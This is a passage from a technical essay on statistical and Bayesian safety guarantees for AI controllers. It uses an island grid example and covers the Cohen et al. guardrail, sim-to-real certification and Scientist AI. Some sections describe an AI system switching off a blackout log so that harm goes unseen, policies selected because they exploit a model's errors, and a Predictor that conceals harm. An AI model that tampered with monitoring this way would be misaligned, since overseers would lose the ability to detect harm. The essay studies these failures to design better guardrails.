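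The difference comes from how much the observed share varies by chance. Its variance is $p(1-p)/n$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every $p$, including one half, so the number of samples it requires grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a rare event the variance is only about $p/n$, and the number grows with $1/\varepsilon$. Better statistical methods would not close the gap, because estimating a probability near one half to five decimal places still takes about $6 \times 10^{10}$ samples with a normal approximation.

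Safety arguments often need only the kind of evidence that takes fewer trials, but a single occurrence among those trials raises the number required from 1.4 million to about 1.7 million. The common transitions also matter, because they determine how often the grid reaches a dangerous state. Interval models handle errors in these transitions better than the simulation lemma, which treats all misplaced probability as if it led straight to disaster. In the island's interval model, an error in how often the grid becomes strained matters only in proportion to the risk that strain brings.

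Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra samples. If the model had a million intervals and the engineers wanted joint confidence of $1-10^{-6}$ in all of them, each interval would need only about twice as many samples as before. But the engineers would have to collect those samples for every state and action, which is hard when some states occur only once a decade.

Estimating the parts is still better than waiting for the whole system to fail. To show with 95% confidence, from blackouts alone, that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the islanders would need about 30,000 years without one. (The 37 years calculated earlier were enough only because the engineers started out 99% sure of a much stricter bound.)

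Engineers can also reduce the number of samples they need by assuming that several transitions depend on the same quantity. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) estimates the shared parameters instead of treating each transition separately, and gets substantially tighter bounds. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) does something similar for models made of loosely connected parts. If the island had 1,000 identical inverters that failed independently, the engineers could collect 1.4 million inverter-seconds in 23 minutes by pooling their records. This depends on the inverters being identical. If half of them come from another manufacturer, the pooled interval may be narrow and wrong for both halves.

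### From simulator to reality

Because simulated samples are easy to generate, many recent papers certify a policy in a simulator and then try to transfer the guarantee to the physical system.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) starts with a simple mathematical model of a wheeled robot and bounds how far its predictions are from those of a detailed simulator. The bound varies with the robot's state and the command it receives. An earlier version of the method ignored randomness in the simulator, and a controller designed with it crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new version bounds the gap in the average next state. It compares the model and the simulator at a grid of states, then uses limits on how quickly each can change to cover the states in between. Sangeerth and colleagues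 assume a limit on the simulator's variance and suggest estimating the rates of change from data. They also assume that the simulator closely approximates the physical robot, so the bound covers only the gap between the model and the simulator.

Conformal prediction uses past gaps between a model and the real system to bound the next gap directly. Suppose the engineers record 99 days on the grid, replay each day in the simulator, and note the largest difference between the measured and simulated frequency of the alternating current. If the next day is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that all orderings of the hundred days are equally likely, its gap has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being larger than all the others. If the largest recorded gap was 0.2 hertz, and the simulated frequency stays at least 0.2 hertz inside its limits, the real frequency will stay within the limits the next day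 with probability at least 99%. In general, for a failure chance of at most $\alpha$ from $n$ days, one uses the gap with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.

This works for a simulator of any quality, since a bad one only produces larger gaps. But bounding the failure chance at 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 recorded days, or about 27 years. The probability is averaged over possible sets of recorded days as well as over the next day, so an unlucky set can give a higher chance of failure. A day under a new controller is not exchangeable with days under the old one, so the method is poorly suited to certifying a controller before anyone has used it.

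*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses that case. A safe baseline policy is already running on the real system, and developers have trained a candidate in a simulator to replace it. The method estimates the candidate's cost on the real system by reweighting the baseline's records. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to choose a recorded action, that step gets a weight of two, and a record's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. The method then computes an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost and promotes the candidate once this bound is below the limit. Developers can check the bound after every batch of data and stop at the first success, which would invalidate the confidence level of an ordinary interval.

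Tangri and Calliess also cover an unlimited series of updates. They limit the total probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy and allot half of that limit to the first stage, a sixth to the next, a twelfth to the third and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. A poor simulator does not weaken the guarantee, but it means the test needs more real data. They tried the method on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

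This guarantee includes no estimate of model error because it uses real records instead of the world model. But if the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to choose each of 20 recorded actions, that record's weight is about a million, and a few such records would dominate the average. The test therefore assumes a known cap on the weights. If the cap cuts off real weight, the bound is too low and makes the candidate look safer than it is, although developers can see part of this in the data. In practice, the candidate has to stay close to the baseline. Bounding rare harms also takes many records. With all the weights at 1, showing at 99% confidence that harm occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 records takes about 46,000 harmless ones.

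### The residual-risk theorem

Developers who do rely on a simulator can at least list what they would need to know. A theorem by He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, does this for robots, self-driving cars and other AI systems with bodies. The residual risk is the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn from real operation. It is at most

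$$\text{failure rate in tests} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}}.$$

$E_{\text{sampling}}$ is the error from running a finite number of simulated tests. $E_{\text{system}}$ is how much the failure probability changes when the real robot replaces the simulated one, and $E_{\text{environment}}$ is how much it then changes when the real surroundings replace the simulated ones. The proof makes these replacements one at a time and adds up the differences.

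The two model errors are well chosen because they count only differences in the probability of scenarios that end in failure, which is close to the definition of an adequate model. This also makes them hard to measure, because engineers must know how often the real world produces the scenarios that are rarest in their data. For aircraft, He et al. cite a target of one failure in a billion flight hours. More simulated tests can make $E_{\text{sampling}}$ arbitrarily small, but they don't change the other two terms.

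They propose combining the tests with formal verification. If a verifier proves that the system is safe in every scenario in a region, the tests need to cover only the remaining scenarios. Their supplement shows that this reduces the sampling error but leaves both model errors unchanged, because scenarios in the verified region never end in failure and so never contributed to those errors.

He and colleagues criticise traditional risk assessment for depending on expert judgement and say their approach can ensure statistical consistency with the real world, but the theorem does not establish this. To estimate the two model errors, they suggest road tests, comparisons of simulated and real scenarios, and estimates of the ratio between real and simulated probabilities. These are sensible research directions, but until one of them yields a proven bound, someone still has to supply values for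 the two errors.

### What the samples have to represent

All the counting methods treat the samples as independent, or nearly so. Badings and colleagues, for instance, assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at earlier steps. Grid data are not independent in this way. The 1.4 million seconds of data used to rule out a 1 in 100,000 event cover 16 days, which might all fall within one spell of calm weather. If conditions hardly change within an hour, the engineers effectively have about 384 observations, and the upper bound on the event's probability rises from 0.001% to about 3.5%.

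The world also has to stay the same while the engineers collect data and for as long as they use the certificate. Collecting 16 days of data for each of 1,000 states and actions would take 44 years, during which the islanders would replace most of their equipment. A more precise bound requires more data, which takes longer to collect, so the engineers would have to rely on older data. He and colleagues respond that most features of an environment are stable for long periods and that developers can update the simulator when it changes. They accept that a change to the AI system itself requires a new verification. Even if developers update the simulator, they would have to rely on old data for the first days after a change in the environment.

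A subtler assumption is that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the state omits temperature, and one strained hour in ten occurs in hot weather, when it has a 1% chance of ending in a blackout, while the others carry no risk. The average risk in the records will be about 0.1%. Over ten strained hours the model predicts a risk of about 1%, but if all ten fall in a heatwave, the true risk is nearly 10%. More data will not correct this, because the interval will narrow around the 0.1% average, which understates the hourly risk in a heatwave tenfold.

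*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, describes the same problem in AI systems that compress what they observe. A model that only has to predict reward can treat two histories as the same even when they differ in something that determines which action is safe. A model can also omit a possible outcome. The shortcuts of Meggendorfer and colleagues assume that engineers know every possible successor of each state. Without that knowledge, engineers need a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition, and enough data to be confident that they have observed every one. An interval around each known transition's probability gives no protection when the real world is not among the candidate models.

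Finally, the data must cover the states that the certified system will visit. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation-based testing depend strongly on this coverage. Even a high coverage figure can mislead, because it may measure the volume of possible inputs covered without showing how often the system encounters them. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a verifier certified 77.1% of the possible inputs to a robot's safety module by volume, and a shield overrode the robot in 7.8% of its steps in a real building. A different building could send the robot into the uncertified 22.9% far more often. The guarantee also requires properly calibrated sensors.

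### Optimising against the model

Coverage can fail when developers choose a policy by searching for low predicted risk. The search selects for policies that are safe, but also for policies that lead to states where the model underestimates risk. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose every available policy has a true blackout risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the limit. The model's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5 in 10,000. For one policy chosen in advance, the chance that the estimate falls below the limit is about 2.3%. If developers try 100 policies with independent errors and keep the one with the lowest estimate, the chance that it passes is about 90%. The model is as accurate as before, but choosing the lowest estimate favors policies whose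 risk it underestimates.

If every true probability is inside its interval, an interval model's worst-case bound holds for all policies at once, including one that an optimiser found using the same data. All the intervals therefore have to be right simultaneously. With 10,000 separate intervals at 99% confidence, one would expect up to 100 to be wrong, and a search would tend to select policies that those errors made look safer. In states with no data, the interval has to run from 0 to 1. The verifier then uses the worst-case probabilities there, and a policy that often enters such states will get no certificate.

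The engineers lose this protection if they fill the gaps by extrapolating, or if the model lacks a relevant variable. Suppose the old operators habitually kept the load on an ageing transformer low. Their records are accurate, but they cover only this cautious operation and contain no failures. The model also has no variable for the transformer's temperature, so it predicts no risk from running the transformer near its rated limit. A new controller does so every evening to save diesel.

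Tangri and Calliess guard against this by forbidding anyone to train or choose the candidate using the current baseline's real data or test outcomes. Even if the candidate fully exploits the simulator's errors, the real data can still reveal those errors because they were not used to select it.

### Confidence levels and model doubt

A confidence of $1-10^{-6}$ describes the procedure that produced the bound, so it does not imply a model doubt of one in a million for the particular model the regulator is assessing. Once the data have been collected, the bound is either true or false, and the probability that it is true depends on more than the procedure.

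If developers submit 1,000 controllers, of which 990 are unsafe, a test with 99% confidence will wrongly pass at most 1% of the unsafe ones on average, or about 10. If it passes 10 unsafe controllers and all 10 safe ones, half of the approved controllers are unsafe, even though the test stayed within its stated error rate. The guarantee in Tangri and Calliess likewise limits the probability that a test will promote an unsafe policy, but it doesn't limit the share of promoted policies that are unsafe.

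To calculate the probability that this controller is unsafe, the regulator would need to know, or assume, how common unsafe controllers were before the test. Bayesian methods start from such a prior probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid these methods because they see no way to justify a prior for such systems in general.

The confidence level also leaves out the chance that the procedure's assumptions are false. If the engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that heat, or some other missing variable, makes the certified bound false, their model doubt is at least 1 in 100, whether the confidence level is 99.99% or 99.9999%. Measuring the transformer's temperature would reduce that doubt more than collecting another million hours of the same kind of records.

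## Bayesian bounds that range over many candidate models

Engineers who suspect that their world model lacks a variable can write another model that includes it. On the island, one candidate might omit the transformer's temperature and another might include it, each in versions with different inverter settings. Bayesian inference gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that candidate, and rescales the products to add up to 1, which yields the posterior probabilities.

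*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a guardrail based on the posterior over theories, the paper's term for candidate world models. When an AI system proposes an action, the guardrail searches for a theory that is plausible given the data but cautious, meaning that it predicts a high probability of harm. The guardrail allows the action only if the probability of harm predicted by this theory is below a threshold.

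They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Suppose nine members put the risk of a blackout from some action at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 20%. The average is about 2.1%, which is nearly ten times too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be too low, whoever is right. But a large committee will nearly always include somebody who predicts disaster, so the guardrail needs a rule for ignoring members whose theories fit the data badly.

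The paper's propositions establish how much the guardrail can safely ignore. They all assume realizability, which here means that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable. The share of inverters that disconnect could be any number between 0 and 1, so the engineers would have to round it, say to the nearest 1%, to keep the list countable.

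### Independent observations

Suppose each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and no two theories predict the same distribution. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 then implies that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on that theory is more probable than any rival.

Write $p_i$ for the posterior of theory $i$ and $h_i$ for the probability of harm that it predicts from the proposed action, with a star for the true theory. Let $c$ be the theory with the highest product $p_i h_i$. Proposition 3.3 states that there is a number $N$ such that, after $N$ or more observations,

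$$h_* \le h_c.$$

The choice of $c$ ensures that $p_c h_c \ge p_* h_*$. After enough observations, $p_* \ge p_c$, so $h_c \ge h_*$.

The proposition does not give a value for $N$, and the bound can be badly wrong before $N$ is reached. Suppose the island's data give a posterior of 99% to a theory on which the action has a 1% chance of causing a blackout, and 1% to a theory on which the chance is 50%. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its blackout probability gives 0.0099 and 0.005, so the guardrail selects the first theory and reports a bound of 1%. If the second theory is true, the actual chance is fifty times the bound. Even the posterior-weighted average over the two theories, about 1.5%, would have been higher.

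How much data it takes for the posterior to favor the true theory over a rival depends on how much their predictions differ. The logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to the rival's grows on average by a fixed amount per observation, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a strained hour on the island has a true 1% chance of ending in a blackout, and a rival theory predicts 0.1%. The divergence is about 0.014 per strained hour. If the rival's prior was 1,000 times the true theory's, it takes about 490 strained hours on average for their posteriors to become equal, or between five and six years of the island's records. But this calculation uses the true probability, which the engineers don't know. They also can't rule out a rival that differs from the true theory only in its predictions about a storm that comes once in thirty years, and it would take far longer for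 the posterior to favor the true theory over that rival.

### Observations that depend on each other

Grid data are not independent, as the calm fortnight in the previous section showed, and an AI system that learns while it acts also changes what it will observe next. Without independence, the posterior probability of the true model may never approach 1, but Cohen and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall very far.

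They work with the reciprocal of the truth's posterior, $W = 1/p_*$. Let $P_i(z)$ be the probability that theory $i$ gives to the next observation being $z$. If $z$ occurs, Bayes' rule changes $W$ to

$$W' = \frac{\sum_i p_i P_i(z)}{p_* P_*(z)}.$$

The true theory generates the observations, so the expected value of $W'$ is the sum of $P_*(z)\,W'$ over the possible $z$. The factor $P_*(z)$ cancels, leaving

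$$\mathbb{E}[W'] \le \frac{1}{p_*}\sum_z \sum_i p_i P_i(z) = \frac{1}{p_*} = W.$$

The double sum is 1 because each theory's predicted probabilities add up to 1, and so do the posteriors. We get an inequality because other theories may give positive probability to observations that are impossible under the true theory. A quantity that never rises in expectation, like $W$, is called a supermartingale.

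Suppose there are two theories that start out equally likely, so $W = 1/0.5 = 2$. The true theory gives a 50% chance that the wind drops in the next hour, and the other gives 90%. If the wind drops, the true theory's posterior probability falls to 0.357 and $W$ rises to 2.8. If it doesn't, the posterior rises to 0.833 and $W$ falls to 1.2. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so the expected value of $W$ after the update is still 2.

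Ville's inequality (1939) states that if a non-negative supermartingale starts at $W_0$, the probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$. Cohen and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is not expected to rise. If the price had a better than one in twenty chance of ever multiplying by twenty, you could buy the share, sell if it reached that price, and make money on average, which contradicts the assumption.

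Let $\pi$ be the truth's prior, so that $W_0 = 1/\pi$, and choose $\lambda = 1/(\delta\pi)$. The probability that $W$ ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $\delta$. This gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth's posterior never falls below $\delta\pi$. The result can't be improved in general. For example, suppose a rival theory assigns probability 1 to a first observation to which the truth assigns probability $\delta$, and the two theories agree on everything afterward. If that observation occurs, the truth's posterior drops and never recovers.

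Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm. The truth is one of the theories, so the highest product $p_i h_i$ on the list is at least $p_* h_*$, which is at least $\delta\pi h_*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it follows that at all times

$$h_* \le \frac{\sup_i\, p_i h_i}{\delta\pi}.$$

Dividing by such a small number often makes the bound useless. With 1,024 theories that are equally likely a priori and $\delta = 0.05$, the division is equivalent to multiplying by 20,480. A single theory with a posterior of 1 in 1,000 that predicts a 10% chance of harm then pushes the bound above 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

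Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 avoid the division by discarding implausible theories. Rank the theories by posterior. Going down the list, keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and everything above it. With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the guardrail keeps the top two theories, because 0.06 is less than a tenth of 0.96. The total never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is sure to stay. If $\alpha < \delta\pi$, the truth therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whenever it is in the set,

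$$h_* \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{set}} h_i.$$

Although the calculation uses a posterior, $1-\delta$ is a confidence level. It covers every moment of operation at once, so it allows for repeated checks, as Tangri and Calliess's test does.

### What the prior costs

The threshold $\alpha$ has to be below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. For 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.00005. At the start every theory has a posterior of about 0.001, so all of them are in the set and the guardrail has to use the highest estimate of harm that any of them gives. A theory ranked near the bottom by posterior drops out only when its posterior has fallen to about a twentieth of its prior.

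A $\delta$ of 0.05 would not satisfy the islanders, though. If the guardrail lets through $n$ actions, each with an estimated risk of at most $C$, the total probability of harm is at most $\delta + nC$. To keep this total below 1 in 10,000 a year, the engineers might allot half of it to each term, which requires a $\delta$ of 0.00005 and an $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller than before.

Large collections of theories are much more demanding. A common choice for an open-ended collection is to write each theory as a computer program and halve its prior for every extra bit of length. A theory that takes 1,000 bits then has a prior of about $2^{-1000}$, and 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of text, which is too few to describe an island grid.

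| Truth's prior | $\delta$ | $\alpha$ must be below | Largest possible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024, all theories equal | 0.05 | 0.000049 | 1,024 theories |
| 1/1,024, all theories equal | 0.00005 | 0.000000049 | 1,024 theories |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 0.05 | $4.7 \times 10^{-303}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{302}$ theories |

Cohen and colleagues prove that the set is always finite. Each theory in it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the set's total posterior, so the set has at most $1/\alpha$ members. For the short program, this upper limit is more than $10^{302}$ theories.

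More data will shrink the set, but some members are very hard to eliminate. One example is the theory that currently fits best, plus a clause that the grid collapses the first time the battery falls below 20% charge. If the battery has never been that low, the amended theory fits the records exactly as well as the original. If the clause takes 100 bits, the amended theory has about $10^{-30}$ of the original's posterior. Any sensible engineer would ignore that, but $10^{-30}$ is far greater than $10^{-303}$, so the guardrail has to count the amended theory and will block the controller from discharging the battery below 20%. Similar clauses exist for every other action the controller has not yet tried.

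Raising $\alpha$ would exclude such theories from the guardrail but weaken the guarantee. For a given $\alpha$, the proposition supports a confidence of at most $1-\alpha/\pi$. With 1,024 theories and an $\alpha$ of 0.001, that limit is below zero. The true theory may well still be in the set, especially if the data support it, but the theorem no longer gives a probability for that.

The engineers also can't determine $\pi$ from the data. If all the theories have the same prior, they know $\pi$ as long as the truth is on the list. If the priors differ, they need a lower limit for the prior of a theory they have not identified. They might decide that no adequate description of the grid needs more than 10,000 bits, but then the confidence level depends on that judgement. It also depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. Listing the inverter share to the nearest 0.01% instead of the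 nearest 1% makes the list a hundred times longer and the permitted $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller.

### The exploding bandit

Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off. The agent can see these features but doesn't know which ones contribute to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of contributing features it has switched on, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible combinations of contributing features as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every reward.

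The machine explodes if a reward is too high. The explosion threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Cohen and colleagues chose this threshold to imitate a user whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes, which counts as a death, or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The guardrail rejects an arm when its estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold $C$.

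They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, for several values of $C$.

| Guardrail | How it estimates harm | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Uses the true theory | Almost no deaths at low $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Posterior predictive | Averages over the posterior | No deaths at low $C$; at higher $C$, frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
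| Proposition 3.3 | Uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm | Few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5 | Uses the most alarming theory in the set | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |

Model error does not cause the deaths under the cheating guardrail. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%.

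With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depends on little beyond the leading theory. It rarely rejected an arm, and the agent died often. Riskier choices earned more reward up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ and high $\alpha$ the agent began to die too early to collect it. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate $\alpha$, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low $\alpha$. This was despite its assumptions being false here, because the observations depended on the agent's earlier choices and some combinations of features were indistinguishable.

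Another 10,000 episodes, in which the agent picked arms at random with no rejections or deaths, tested how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which reaches zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.001. For larger values, the measured frequency was far above this bound. But among arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms. A developer who looked only at that frequency might choose a large $\alpha$ and get a guardrail that tends to fail on the actions it is meant to stop.

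The experiment is also about as favourable to Bayesian methods as one could make it. The secret combination came from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, and 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. Even so, the range of $\alpha$ where the theorem gives a guarantee was close to the range where the agent could do hardly anything.

### Caution, computation and error

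Cohen and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They want a limit on how far the guardrail can overestimate harm, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea. Its agent has a prior over a universal class of theories and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's total shortfall compared with the best mentor grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall tends to zero. It also proves that the agent, when acting on its own, won't cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has caused it. On the island, an experienced operator could be the mentor who first takes the battery below 20%. The agent would then be about as safe as the operator, whose reliability the theorem doesn't cover. Nobody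 can run the agent yet, because the paper leaves computable approximations for future work.

The guardrail is also hard to compute. No computer can go through $10^{302}$ theories, so Cohen and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the posterior, a technique called amortized inference. They point out that finding the members of the set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A network whose probabilities are accurate to within 0.001 would be excellent for most purposes, but too imprecise to show whether a theory's probability is above or below a threshold of 0.00005.

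Their last open problem is how to correct for the network's errors. If the engineers knew that its estimate of the truth's posterior was never more than 100 times too low, they could make $\alpha$ 100 times smaller and keep the guarantee. That would make the guardrail even more cautious, and they would have to establish the factor of 100 without knowing which theory is true. The average error on test problems can't replace this bound, because an agent that searches for permitted actions may find the ones where the network underestimates harm. Cohen and colleagues raise this possibility, which is the same selection effect that makes a policy look safe in a faulty simulator.

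Harm can be hard to observe. Suppose one theory predicts blackouts and another predicts entries in the blackout log. While the log works, they make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their posteriors. An AI system that learned to switch off the log would then look safe under the second theory. Cohen and colleagues show that with a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably remain in the set until the log first fails. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about real blackouts, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A small $\alpha$ is useful here, but it also keeps other, unwanted theories in the set.

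### From theories to a Predictor

Bengio calls his broader plan for such a system Scientist AI. The system would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and could act as a guardrail for AI agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term version, in which developers train a world model and an inference machine from scratch to approximate the posterior. They might use GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to sample objects such as theories in proportion to a score. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

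*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that conventional software can reliably check candidate Bayesian inferences produced by neural networks. This is right for the arithmetic. Given a list of theories and the probability each assigns to the data, a program can confirm the ratios between their posteriors. But it can't confirm that the network has listed every theory that matters, and the bound in Proposition 4.5 fails if the true theory is missing.

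By 2026 the design had changed to centre on a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Developers first label the training data so that "the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" can enter as a fact, while a newspaper forecast enters only as the fact that somebody made it. The Predictor treats the truth of the forecast as a hidden variable and estimates it. Another network, the Explainer, can propose hidden variables that bear on a question, and the Predictor then averages its answer over their possible values.

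The guardrail now uses estimates of harm from the Predictor instead of searching for a cautious theory. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and the system withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The Predictor's target is the posterior average over all causal models, so this guardrail is close to the posterior predictive guardrail of the bandit experiment. It avoids the paralysis caused by theories with a posterior of $10^{-30}$, but it loses the protection that a maximum provides when the true theory has a small posterior and its rivals predict no harm.

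The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. An increase of 0.1 raises a risk of 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million, but a risk of 10% to about 10.9%. Anyone with an absolute limit, like the islanders' 1 in 10,000, would also have to estimate the risk when the system stays silent.

### The 2026 safety theorem

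In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove a new theorem for this design about the danger that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that conceals harm. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a limit, compared with a system that never answers.

They sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. At every stage of training,

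$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R.$$

Within each band the dangerous fraction is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R$, so the average over bands can't exceed $C_{\text{bad}} R$ either. To use invented figures, if one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither the worst-band fraction nor the multiplier is directly computable in practice.

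They give reasons to expect both $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R$ to be small. $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it doesn't steer the Predictor towards dangerous ones. $R$ should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot severely harms 100 users, and each user's conversations include 100 critical turns. If a random Predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly approving any one turn, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

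That figure depends almost entirely on independence, which Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not assume. Suppose instead that a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise that flattery can make people dependent, leads a Predictor to approve every dangerous turn. If 1% of Predictors have this blind spot, 1% approve all 10,000 turns. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in the appendix, noting that dangerous Predictors may stop being rare if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary without much increasing its loss. Shared errors seem more likely to me than independent ones when a guardrail has to judge the same kind of situation thousands of times.

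Bengio and colleagues propose that developers test the claim that $R$ is small by creating many Predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. They add that such a search could refute the claim but couldn't certify it. By the counting methods of the previous section, finding no dangerous Predictor among a million random ones from a band would show only, with 99% confidence, that the fraction of dangerous Predictors in that band is below about 5 in a million. Developers would have to repeat this for every band, and they would need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous Predictor.

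The most important change for model error is that the 2026 theorem measures danger under the posterior, whereas Proposition 4.5 bounds the probability of harm under the true theory. The posterior therefore takes over the role of the world model, and the guarantee is again relative to a model. If the island's data contain too little about hot transformers for the posterior to reflect the hazard, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it too, and will not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues explicitly treat the adequacy of the posterior as a separate question, and they exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

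They also need the ideal system, whose guardrail uses the exact posterior, to stay within the harm limit over its whole deployment. The limit on each answer does not guarantee this, because many small increases can add up, so somebody has to check or assume it for each use.

### How close is the Predictor to the posterior?

The paper's case for accuracy concerns how closely the Predictor matches the posterior. One result covers false confidence, such as when the Predictor puts the risk of harm below 0.5% but the posterior puts it above 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of questions with errors like this shrinks to zero as training continues, assuming that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. The proof gives no error rate for a Predictor after finite training, and the remaining errors could be concentrated in rare, dangerous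 questions.

The paper reports no implementation. It gives only a list of requirements for labelling the training data, and it leaves to future work how to approximate the posterior efficiently with calibrated uncertainty. LawZero's research page lists an experimental paper, but that paper is on a different subject, whether language models can detect noise that researchers add to their internal activations.

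Measuring the gap directly is difficult because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a problem of realistic size. Developers could train a Predictor on small problems like the exploding bandit, where a computer can calculate the posterior for all 1,024 theories, and compare the Predictor's answers with the exact ones. They would then have to estimate how much larger the error becomes when there are too many theories to list.

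Coherence is easier to test, because the test requires only the model's own answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests it in current frontier language models, which have had no Scientist AI training. The test has a model infer a hidden variable from evidence, and checks whether its direct estimate matches the average that its other estimates imply. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that the island's inverters will disconnect, a 40% chance of a blackout if they do and a 1% chance if they don't. These answers imply a blackout risk of 4.9%. If the model's direct answer is 2%, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

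A disagreement of this kind proves that the model's answers do not all come from a single posterior. Agreement proves much less, because consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that put the chance of disconnection at 1% and the overall risk at 1.39% would pass the test even if half the island's inverters were about to switch off.

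## When the real world is not among the candidate models

A posterior divides a total probability of 1 among the candidate models. Data can only shift probability from one candidate to another, so if the true model is not a candidate, false models share all of it.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved which false models those are. Under suitable conditions, the posterior settles on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. (Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If the real distribution is $P^*$, the logarithm of the ratio between the posteriors of candidates $i$ and $j$ grows on average by

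$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_j) - D(P^* \,\|\, P_i)$$

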